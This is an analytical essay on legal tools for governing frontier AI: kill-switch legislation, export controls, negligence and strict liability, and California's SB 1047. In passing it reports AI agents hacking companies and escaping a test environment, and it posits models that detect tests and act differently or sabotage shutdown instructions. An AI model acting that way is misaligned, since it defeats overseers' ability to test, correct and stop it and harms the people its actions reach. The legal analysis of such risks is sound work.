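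Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal theory plausible but uncertain. Weights are technology that a company can export, but ordinary customers never receive them. Some of a model's answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology, but that would not obviously justify blocking every answer. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and in January the House passed a bill to extend them to some remote access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog adds that the letter required a licence for the two models themselves and did not mention particular answers, which makes the theory about answers harder to apply.

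The two sides also disagreed about the facts. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. If Anthropic was right, the stop averted a share of harm close to zero, because an attacker could use another model, and it was unjustified at almost any probability of harm. The stop also weakened security, since the models' users included people defending networks, as the think tank CEPA points out. No neutral body was responsible for deciding which account was correct.

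The controls lasted 18 days. When they ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Another developer could not learn from this statement how to avoid a similar order or get one lifted.

| Power | What must happen first | What officials can order | How the company can contest it |
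|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A covered incident outside testing | Anything proportionate, up to a shutdown | Petition within 48 hours; D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
| EU AI Act (in force) | For risk-reduction measures, an evaluation that finds a serious concern | Risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU | Reply to the Commission; EU courts |
| Export controls (in force; reach over hosted models disputed) | A private letter from the Commerce Department | A licence requirement for foreign users | Apply for a licence; limited court review |

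Court review of export controls is limited because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order breached the Constitution, but that is usually harder than showing that an official acted unreasonably. Transformer's opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the fastest and least answerable instrument the administration had, which is a fair description of its legal position. Officials can also make requests without a formal order, and a company that agrees then has no order to appeal. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

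### The case for and against government kill switches

Klaassen and Frazier object that lawmakers have left unclear who would order a shutdown and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act names the official, so the objection about who decides is weaker against it than against kill-switch proposals in general. Their objection about when a shutdown is justified is stronger, because the bill defines concealment and loss of control so broadly.

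The sponsors present the bill's response as graduated. Lieu, in *AI is already too powerful* (2026), describes a shutdown as a last resort, used only "when nothing less will do". The bill requires an order to be proportionate, but it does not require the Secretary to try a milder measure first or explain why it would fail. One added sentence would make the bill match Lieu's description.

Bill Gates objects partly on timing, because he thinks models can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down. According to Slashdot's *Bill Gates Says an AI 'Kill Switch' Isn't Enough* (2026), he does not oppose a kill switch, but he considers people using AI for cyberattacks or bioterrorism the more urgent danger, and wants companies to monitor powerful models and record exactly what users do with them. Lieu had argued on CNBC in August, several weeks before Gates spoke, that the bill was urgent because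 advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorisation, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

Both men can be right. The intrusions show that agents can do damage nobody intended, but they don't show that developers were unable to switch the agents off. Gates's argument does reveal a gap in the bill, whose list of incidents mostly covers misbehaving models and hardly covers people who misuse them. His argument is a good reason to add misuse to the list and require better monitoring, but it gives little reason to drop the shutdown requirement.

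An opinion piece in the security publication CyberScoop argues that a mandatory kill switch would create a point of failure in banking, power and water systems. An intruder who took control of the switch, or forged a government order, could shut down services across the country. Lieu points out that power grids and subways already have kill switches.

Developers that host their own models can already cut off their customers, so much of this danger exists without the bill. The bill would add an outside authority whose orders staff expect to obey quickly, and an attacker could exploit that expectation. Companies and Homeland Security should therefore agree in advance on how to authenticate an order. However, the selective controls the bill would require could let a company obey some orders with much less disruption than Anthropic's worldwide withdrawal caused in June.

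Political misuse is the hardest objection to answer, because critics already suspect it in the one case so far. The Defense Department had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?*. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. These facts don't prove that the order was punishment, but outsiders had no good way to rule that out because the government published neither the order nor its reasons.

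Lieu treats the June episode as an argument for the bill. In his account, Washington had to improvise with a "blunt trade instrument" that had no defined thresholds and no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, also criticizes the lack of a standard process. The bill would be an improvement because it lists grounds for an order and provides for a report to Congress and ordinary court review. But it would not repeal the export-control power, so an administration could still avoid the new procedure by sending a private letter under that power.

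Lieu also compares the bill with existing powers to recall food, toys and cars. Those powers give companies more protection. Before ordering a food recall, the Food and Drug Administration must normally give the company a chance to act voluntarily, and it must offer an informal hearing within two days of the order. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has two days to file a petition, which the Secretary can reject by not answering.

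The bill's other safeguard, consultation, involves only officials whom the president can dismiss at will. Shortly before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more independent process, in which the government could block a model that third-party assessment finds unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" (quoted by Rozenshtein). Congress could add that protection and still let the Secretary order an immediate stop. The Secretary would have to give written reasons within a day, and the order would lapse after a week unless an independent technical assessment supported it and a court agreed to extend it.

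## What reasonable care means in negligence law

Anyone injured by a developer's AI model can sue the developer for negligence, whether or not an AI statute covers the case, and even if the developer never received a shutdown order. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung explained in Lawfare that a company owes a general duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

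Negligence is a tort, meaning a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can sue. State judges have built most American tort law case by case, so it differs from state to state. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes the standard summary, the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. Courts need not follow it, but they often do.

### What a plaintiff must prove

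A negligence claim has four elements:

1. Duty: the developer owed the plaintiff a duty of care.
2. Breach: the developer failed to take reasonable care.
3. Causation: that failure led to the injury.
4. Damage: the plaintiff suffered a kind of harm that negligence law compensates.

CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)* explains that the judge first decides whether a duty exists, and the jury considers whether the defendant breached it only if one does. The plaintiff must persuade the jury that breach, causation and damage are each more likely than not.

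Duty is seldom the hardest element to establish when people are physically hurt. According to Stapleton (2009), courts applying section 7 of the Restatement presume a duty if the defendant's conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Training, storing or releasing a dangerous model creates such a risk. A judge can still rule, usually on public policy grounds, that no duty exists for a whole class of cases.

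The damage element may defeat more claims. Negligence law covers injury and property damage but seldom covers purely financial loss. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes one such loss, in which OpenAI's agent Operator reportedly spent someone's money without permission. If an agent disabled a payment network for a day, thousands of shops would lose sales, but most could not recover those losses because their property was not damaged. A disaster could therefore pass a statute's $500 million threshold and still leave most of its victims without a negligence claim.

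Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that courts narrow this gap by recognising a duty to take care not to release an agent that does things, such as fraud, that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. No court is bound to accept the proposal, so for now a defrauded customer may do better to sue for breach of contract.

Under California's standard jury instruction on breach, jurors compare the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonably careful person in the same position. A defendant is negligent for doing something such a person would have avoided, or for omitting something such a person would have done. When the defendant is a company, jurors consider what a reasonably careful company would have done. The Restatement lists three main factors, drawn from a case about a barge: how likely harm was, how severe it could be,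 and how burdensome it would have been to prevent.

### Learned Hand's formula

On 4 January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in Manhattan and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. It sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. Its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose.

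The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless with its own property, because an owner at fault would recover less. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

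B < P × L

Hand did not put numbers into the formula. He reasoned that it was fair to require an attendant on board during daylight working hours, because tugs were constantly moving barges in the crowded wartime harbour. He left open whether one had to stay at night, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". The barge's owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

A safeguard rarely removes a risk entirely, so the useful value of P is the amount by which the safeguard would have reduced the probability. Suppose a safeguard costs an AI developer $40 million a year and the disaster it guards against would cost $20 billion. If the safeguard cuts the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.4 percentage points, it saves

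0.004 × $20 billion = $80 million

in expected loss. That is twice its cost, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. If the safeguard cuts the chance by only 0.1 points, it saves $20 million, and reasonable care does not require it. The break-even point is $40 million / $20 billion, or 0.2 points. The developer made the same kind of comparison when it decided whether to shut down a model, but here a jury makes it afterwards.

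Whether reasonable care requires another safeguard depends partly on those the developer already has. Suppose the yearly chance of disaster is 0.5% without any safeguards, and the first safeguard reduces it to 0.1%. A second safeguard also costs $40 million and halves whatever risk remains without it. Added to the first, it would reduce the chance of disaster by only 0.05 points and expected harm by $10 million, so the developer could reasonably omit it. It would have been worth its cost if used alone, because it would then have reduced the chance by 0.25 points and expected harm by $50 million. A plaintiff therefore gains little by listing many safeguards that the developer lacked, unless at least one was worth adding to those it had.

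The burden B and the loss L both include effects on people other than the developer, as in a shutdown decision. If a filter blocks vaccine research worth $60 million a year along with dangerous requests, its burden rises from $40 million to $100 million, which exceeds the $80 million it saves. Ramakrishnan considers counting effects on others a major advantage of negligence law, because AI models provide many benefits that their developers can't charge for.

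Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and California's instruction doesn't mention it. The formula is more useful to a developer choosing precautions, or an auditor checking the choice, because it shows which estimate the decision depends on. In the example, an auditor only needs to know whether the reduction is above or below 0.2 points.

### Industry custom and special expertise

In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. A weather station broadcast forecasts twice a day. Four other tows had taken shelter, but these two tugs had no working radio. Their owner had not supplied any, and the masters' own sets were out of order.

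In the Second Circuit case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the owner argued that the industry had not generally adopted radios. Hand rejected this defence because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that courts must ultimately decide what to require. There was no settled custom, since one company supplied radios and the others relied on their crews to provide them. Hand held that when some operators thought a device necessary, the court could at least say that they were right and the others too slack.

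The Restatement similarly treats following custom as evidence of care and departing from it as evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, one company's choice can become evidence against the rest. OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to verify an alert. If a rival's software suspended suspect agents immediately and rarely made mistakes, a plaintiff could cite that system to show that the faster method was practical. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, warns that developers who fall short of the industry's leading safety practices may increase their liability.

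In medical malpractice cases, by contrast, courts usually let the profession's customary practice define reasonable care. But in 1974 a Washington court held eye doctors negligent for omitting a glaucoma test that their profession did not routinely give to patients under 40. According to Ramakrishnan, Bryan Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) and Chinmayi Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) suggest a professional standard of care for AI developers, modeled on the one for doctors.

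A professional standard like medicine's would spare jurors from settling technical disputes that divide experts. But medicine has licensing boards, long training and decades of published results, while a few competing companies largely determine custom in frontier AI. If their custom became the legal standard, they could all skip an expensive precaution without being negligent. Until the field has independent standards, *The T.J. Hooper* is the better model because it lets courts find an industry's customary precautions inadequate.

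Expertise raises the level of care the law requires. Under the Restatement, a jury takes account of any knowledge or skill the defendant has beyond most people's. An ordinary software company might not know that some models behave differently when they detect a test, but a frontier developer does, so it can't rely on a clean test result as an outsider might. If its own tests show that a model sabotages shutdown instructions in 30% of runs, the jury will consider what a careful company with those results would have done.

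A developer can't safely avoid liability by refusing to test, because it is also responsible for dangers it should have known about. But Ramakrishnan warns that liability still discourages testing. Test records can help a plaintiff prove causation. They can also show that the company knew of the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages (money awarded to punish the defendant, on top of compensation). Drug companies have the same incentive not to test, but regulators require testing.

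### Why obeying a statute is not enough

The defence in *The T.J. Hooper* could not rely on the federal radio statute either. Hand found it irrelevant because it required certain ships to carry a transmitter to call for help, while the tugs had needed a receiver to get forecasts.

Under the Restatement, compliance with a relevant statute is evidence of care, but a jury may still decide that the defendant should have done more. A developer could comply fully with SB 53 by publishing a weak safety framework and following it. The legislature found in SB 53 that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", which suggests that it did not regard compliance as the whole of a developer's duty. Other bills, such as California's SB 1047, list the factors that define care.

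Under section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), breaking a statute without an excuse is negligence in itself if the statute was designed to prevent the type of accident the violation caused and to protect people like the victim. The jury then doesn't need to weigh costs and risks. In California, a violation only creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut. One excuse the Restatement recognizes is that the defendant took reasonable care in trying to comply.

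Suppose a developer promised in its framework to test whether each of its models could help with cyberattacks, then released one without the test. If someone used that model to attack a hospital, the hospital could argue that the developer had broken a law meant to prevent such attacks. It would still have to prove that the test would have prevented or reduced the damage. If the developer's only violation was to report the attack three days late, the delay would not have caused the original damage.

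A legislature can create a safe harbour, which gives a company a complete defence to liability if it takes specified steps. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists safe harbours among six policy tools that participants proposed. A safe harbour gives developers certainty, but it removes their legal reason to adopt better safeguards invented later.

### Unprecedented harm and disputed probabilities

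A defendant need only be able to foresee the general kind of harm, so a mass-casualty disaster could be foreseeable even though no AI model has yet caused one. Developers have been publishing warnings. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of them had reached that point, as Ramakrishnan recounts. Since the Hugging Face intrusion in July, a developer could hardly call an escape from a test environment unforeseeable either.

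Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours stricter liability, argues in a July 2026 manuscript discussed by Ramakrishnan that some failures come from behaviour that nobody can yet predict or prevent. In those cases, a court can't name a reasonable precaution that the developer omitted, so the victim's negligence claim fails.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite such a risk may itself be careless. In 2014, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no lawsuit in which an AI developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions. California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

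Ramakrishnan's account of the law is better, because a careful company can respond to unpredictability by waiting or releasing a model to fewer people. Weil's concern still applies if a jury decides the model's benefits justified the release. The developer would then keep the profits from a risk it had knowingly taken, while the victims would get no compensation.

Jurors will also hear conflicting estimates of the risk, but uncertainty about a probability is no reason to treat it as zero. Suppose one expert testifies that a $40 million safeguard would have cut the yearly chance of a $20 billion disaster by 0.05 percentage points, and another says 0.5 points. The expected saving is $10 million on the first estimate and $100 million on the second. A company that found both equally credible would have expected to save $55 million, which is enough to justify the safeguard.

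Such a company might also have a duty to investigate. If a $2 million study could establish which expert was right, and the company would otherwise leave the safeguard out, the study would have a 50% chance of leading it to adopt a safeguard worth $60 million more than it cost. The study would therefore be worth $30 million on average, fifteen times its price.

The jury should judge the risk as a careful company would have seen it at the time. This is hard because jurors know the disaster happened, which makes it seem more probable than it did beforehand. A developer's best protection is a dated estimate of the risk that records the reasons behind it and the views of staff who disagreed.

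### Misuse by other people

In many of the worst scenarios, a criminal uses the model. Under the Restatement, a company can be negligent for giving someone else a foreseeable opportunity to do harm. But courts limit this principle when the company's conduct is ordinary and useful. For example, they have ruled that car dealers have no duty to check whether customers hold valid driving licences.

Courts demand more care from those who handle extremely dangerous things. In 2008, Florida's Supreme Court recognised that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. The closest AI comparison is a developer that stores the weights of a model able to design pathogens. A duty to secure those weights is easier to establish than a duty to prevent every harmful use of a general-purpose chatbot.

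Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into databases and steals cryptocurrency. Making the developer pay automatically for the theft would discourage it from letting the model teach anyone, so Ramakrishnan would leave room for judges to limit the duty. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, has argued for a much broader limit, with liability only for specific applications and never for the underlying model. Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption for misuse indefensible. That is right at least where only the developer can take the precaution, since a hospital using an application can't secure the developer's weights or test the model before release.

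In its study, RAND found considerable uncertainty about how courts would treat misuse and expected states to differ. A developer that sells nationwide should therefore plan for the stricter states.

### Proving that the missing safeguard mattered

The plaintiff has to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, which is harder than proving that its model did. If the developer skipped a safety test, the plaintiff must show that the test would probably have led the developer to add a safeguard or delay the release, and that this would have prevented the harm. Weil argues that the opacity of AI models will make this difficult.

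A plaintiff can prove negligence under Hand's test and still fail to prove causation. In the earlier example, the safeguard cuts the yearly chance of disaster by 0.4 percentage points. If the chance without it is 0.5%, the safeguard would prevent four out of five disasters, so its absence probably caused any disaster that occurs. If the chance without it is 2%, the safeguard would prevent only one in five. The expected saving is $80 million in both cases, so the developer is negligent in both, but on these figures alone the plaintiff would lose the second case.

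Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax the proof of causation when strict proof would defeat a class of deserving plaintiffs. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about a prescribed overdose, the appeals court allowed the trial judge to infer causation because the mistake increased the risk of a certain kind of harm and that harm followed. In a 1962 shipping case, a captain chose not to search for a crew member who had been missing for more than five hours. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the man, but the appeals court awarded full damages.

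These cases help a plaintiff who has strong evidence of carelessness. A court might still decline to relax the rule for AI, so an auditor should not assume either outcome.

The causation rule may also encourage riskier releases. A developer that hosts its model can keep logs that show whether an attacker used it, while an attacker who downloads the weights may leave no such record. Publishing the weights therefore makes some claims harder to prove. Negligence law partly offsets this advantage, because a jury may decide that publishing the weights was itself careless.

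### Losses larger than the company's assets

A company can't pay more than it has, so the threat of damages deters it less once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a developer at risk of bankruptcy a better reason to take precautions, because care can save it from liability altogether. Negligence also lets the company's lawyers argue for safety measures as protection against bankruptcy.

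Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and could cause $200 billion in damage. The table uses the costs and risks of three safety programmes from that example to show what each would cost the developer on average, including damages up to $5 billion. The negligence columns assume that courts never make mistakes.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's total, strict liability | Developer's total, negligence (court requires comprehensive) | Developer's total, negligence (court requires advanced) |
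|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Hand's formula requires the comprehensive programme because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and reduces expected damage by a further $800 million. But a developer that considers only its own money would choose the basic programme under strict liability, and also under negligence if the court correctly required the comprehensive one. Negligence would lead the developer to choose the advanced programme instead only if the court set a lower standard.

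Ramakrishnan is therefore right that negligence can do better than strict liability here, but the advantage is limited. With these figures, the developer would choose the comprehensive programme under negligence if it had more than $30 billion to lose, while under strict liability the threshold would be $37.5 billion. The size of the company's assets matters more than the choice of rule. Reputation and executives' fear for their careers add some pressure that the table leaves out.

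Liability could even make a failing company more reckless. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment for one disaster has little left to lose, so it may gamble on a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### Strict liability, punitive damages and the sceptics

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes replacing negligence with strict liability for frontier AI. The paper compares frontier development to blasting with dynamite. Courts class blasting as abnormally dangerous, so those who do it must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Under strict liability, victims would no longer have to identify a missing precaution. Developers would also have a reason to reduce risks that no court knows about, because they would have to pay for any resulting harm.

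Courts would struggle to adopt this without a statute. The Restatement's rule excludes activities in common use, and Ramakrishnan expects dangerous AI capabilities to become common as more companies develop them. Courts have also generally declined to apply the rule to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. A legislature could remove both obstacles, but it would still have to separate abnormally dangerous capabilities from ordinary ones. Finding weaknesses in computer code, for instance, helps both attackers and defenders.

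Strict liability alone would not solve the problem of bankruptcy. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that nobody could pay compensation afterwards. Weil therefore also proposes that courts collect some of the expected liability earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases.

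Suppose an agent causes $10 million in damage, and the conduct behind it also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected catastrophic loss is $100 million. If only one in ten developers that behave this way ends up in court, that one would have to pay $1 billion for the group to bear its full expected catastrophic loss.

That award would be 100 times the compensation. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages much above nine times compensation would rarely be constitutional, and a state legislature can't simply remove this obstacle to Weil's proposal. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen, which is harder to estimate than what they assess now.

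In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also concedes that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. The size of the award should therefore depend on how much preventing the small harm would reduce the large risk. By February 2026, Weil's plan also included compulsory liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities (Harvard College, 2026). This addresses the weakness in the table, provided that insurers can tell a good safety programme from a poor one and charge accordingly.

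Ramakrishnan prefers smaller changes to negligence law. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by urging a user to commit suicide, the jury could infer without further evidence that its developer was careless. This rule would help plaintiffs who can't find out what happened inside the company. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) addresses the same problem by proposing that developers document their safety work, because secrecy about testing and safeguards makes it hard to establish who should be liable. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, in a forthcoming article that Ramakrishnan cites, would divide AI harms among negligence, product liability, strict liability and no liability at all.

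The scholars disagree most about what liability can achieve. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argued that it directly addresses the central problem by making developers pay for risks they otherwise impose on others. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung had given it a supporting role until proper regulation arrived. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw on experience with cybersecurity in a 2026 article on the limits of regulating AI safety through liability and insurance.

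In September 2024, Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. As models have improved, he has come to consider liability alone inadequate, because dangerous capabilities are emerging and the fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating them. He wants the law to require developers to look for severe risks, and to give independent experts the power to check their work before anyone is hurt.

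## How legislators wrote care into AI statutes

California's SB 1047 would have made developers look for severe risks before releasing a model and hire outside auditors to check their work. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, reworded its main safety duty several times between February and August 2024, and each wording would have required a developer to show something different.

### From excluding a danger to taking care

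The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), focused on what a model could do. Before training, a developer had to determine whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it could enable a harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a $500 million cyberattack, that would be significantly harder to cause without the model. The developer had to leave a safety margin and allow for changes others might make to the model after training.

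If a developer could rule out the danger and certified this under penalty of perjury, the bill exempted it from most other duties. Otherwise, the developer could still train the model unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It then had to have a shutdown capability and a safety protocol, and follow official guidance and industry best practices.

Developers can't easily rule out a danger in a model that doesn't exist yet. The bill offered a shortcut for models that would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model already known to be safe. That would have helped frontier developers little, because they are usually trying to beat existing models.

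In April, an amended *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* made the determination optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". The draft of 5 June then relaxed the test. To claim the exemption, a developer had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked a hazardous capability and would not come close to one. The draft specified only that "reasonable assurance" did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". The bill had used the same phrase since February as the test for a developer's safety protocol.

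By July legislators had removed the exemption, so the full set of duties applied to every model above the bill's size threshold. They had also changed the bill's focus from a model's capabilities to the risk it posed. A model with knowledge of how to make a pathogen has a hazardous capability whatever its developer does, but it may pose little risk if reliable filters block the dangerous answers and thieves can't reach the weights.

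In August, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave in unexpected ways and that nobody could foresee every harm.

Suppose there is a 3% chance, on the best available evidence, that a model could help a novice make a pathogen. Under the February wording, the developer could hardly have ruled out the possibility, so it would have had to accept all the duties. Under the June wording, it might have argued that 97% confidence was reasonable assurance, though a court might have wanted more with thousands of lives at stake. Under the August wording, a court would have examined how the developer arrived at 3% and what it did to reduce the risk, such as adding a filter or limiting the model to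 vetted laboratories.

The last change made the duty easier to meet. A developer with too little evidence can't give reasonable assurance, however hard it has tried, but it may still have taken reasonable care if a careful developer could not have found out more.

### What the final text required

The final text required the developer to write a safety and security protocol before training began. The protocol had to include protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to include a testing procedure and explain how the tests accounted for later changes, such as a user removing the safeguards. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year and publish a redacted copy. The attorney general could demand the full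 version.

A separate clause required developers to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks. A developer that followed the protocol therefore still had to take any precaution the protocol left out if a careful developer would have taken it.

The developer had a second set of duties to meet before releasing the model or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation. It had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to add appropriate safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count as critical harm.

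The bill then banned release, and the same internal uses, if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This clause did not mention care, so a developer that tested diligently but wrongly concluded that the risk was reasonable would have violated its literal terms. A court might have judged the risk by what a careful developer could have known at the time, but the bill left that open. Anyone who copies the ban should state whether it covers risks that nobody could have detected.

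The yearly audit covered all of these duties, so before any harm had occurred, an auditor would have had to judge whether the developer was taking reasonable care. The developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the audit report but not to adopt its recommendations. Each year the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have had to sign a statement of compliance that included an assessment of the risk that the protocol would prove insufficient even if everyone followed it. That assessment would have been valuable evidence in court because it recorded what senior management knew.

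In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, four considerations were "relevant but not conclusive":

1. The quality of its protocol.
2. How faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol.
3. Whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior, in quality and implementation, to those of developers of comparably powerful models.
4. The quality and rigour with which it investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

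The list began in the February version, which required a proposed state agency to consider similar factors when drafting model jury instructions for lawsuits by injured people. One of those factors was whether following the protocol might have avoided the particular harm. The final list omits this factor, probably because it concerns causation and the attorney general could also sue when no harm had occurred.

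Because the factors were not conclusive, a developer could have lost even if its protocol matched its rivals', if the whole industry was careless, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, and one with a poor protocol could have won if its staff had taken better precautions than the document required. None of the factors mentions the cost of a precaution or the probability of harm, but a court would have considered both in deciding what was reasonable. Developers would have had difficulty applying the third factor to themselves, because they would have seen only redacted versions of their rivals' protocols.

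### Lawsuits before any harm

The July draft let the state seek large penalties for an inadequate protocol even if nobody had been hurt. In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) objected that the science of AI safety was too new for this. The company had spent months drafting its own framework and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the framework to a product launch. It argued that state officials might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe.

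Anthropic proposed that each company decide what to include in its protocol. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only if a company failed to write, publish or implement a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk to the public. After a catastrophe, a company would share liability if its protocol fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the harm.

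Wiener accepted part of this. The August amendments limited civil penalties for breaking safety duties to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. They also made the protocol's quality a factor in judging care and dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, a state agency that would have issued safety guidance.

The amendments limited penalties more than lawsuits. Before any harm occurred, the attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) gives the example of an order to fix an egregious vulnerability. Calvin described the bar for an injunction as "high but reachable", because California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

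In a second letter, sent to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) judged that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It was not certain of this, and it still thought the state might overuse injunctions.

For a model that took $300 million of computing power to train, the maximum penalty would have been $30 million for a first violation and $90 million for a later one. The power to seek an injunction was worth keeping because a developer can't pay damages beyond its assets. Anthropic's objection also applied less to this power than to a state rulebook, because the attorney general would have had to convince a judge that a particular model was dangerous.

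### Could anyone know what complied?

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, called the bill "troublingly vague" in a letter of 2 August about the July draft. That draft explained reasonable assurance only as something short of certainty. Company officers would have had to decide, under penalty of perjury, which risks to disclose and how serious they were. Auditors would have had no standard measures of AI safety. The firm predicted that lawyers would tell startups to list every conceivable risk, making the disclosures less informative.

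Two weeks later, the amendments removed the perjury penalty and the phrase "reasonable assurance", which strengthened the supporters' reply. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, tort law already requires everyone to take reasonable care, and the bill made that duty clearer. American courts also tolerate this kind of wording, even in criminal law. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that an antitrust law was too vague because guilt depended on whether a restraint of trade was unreasonable.

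The supporters were right that the standard was old, but an engineer still couldn't know from it whether 200 hours of expert testing for biological risks is enough or whether a careful developer would do 2,000. Jurors judging a driver can draw on their own experience, and courts can draw on thousands of earlier cases, but frontier AI has almost no such cases. Andreessen Horowitz was also right that the bill would have created new liability, because the attorney general could have sued without an injured plaintiff, and ordinary negligence claims for purely financial loss often fail.

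The bill's critics, however, wanted incompatible things. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill gave too little guidance, while Anthropic feared that a state agency would give too much. Legislators removed the agency from the bill and required developers only to "consider" official guidance, which gave developers more freedom but less certainty about how to comply.

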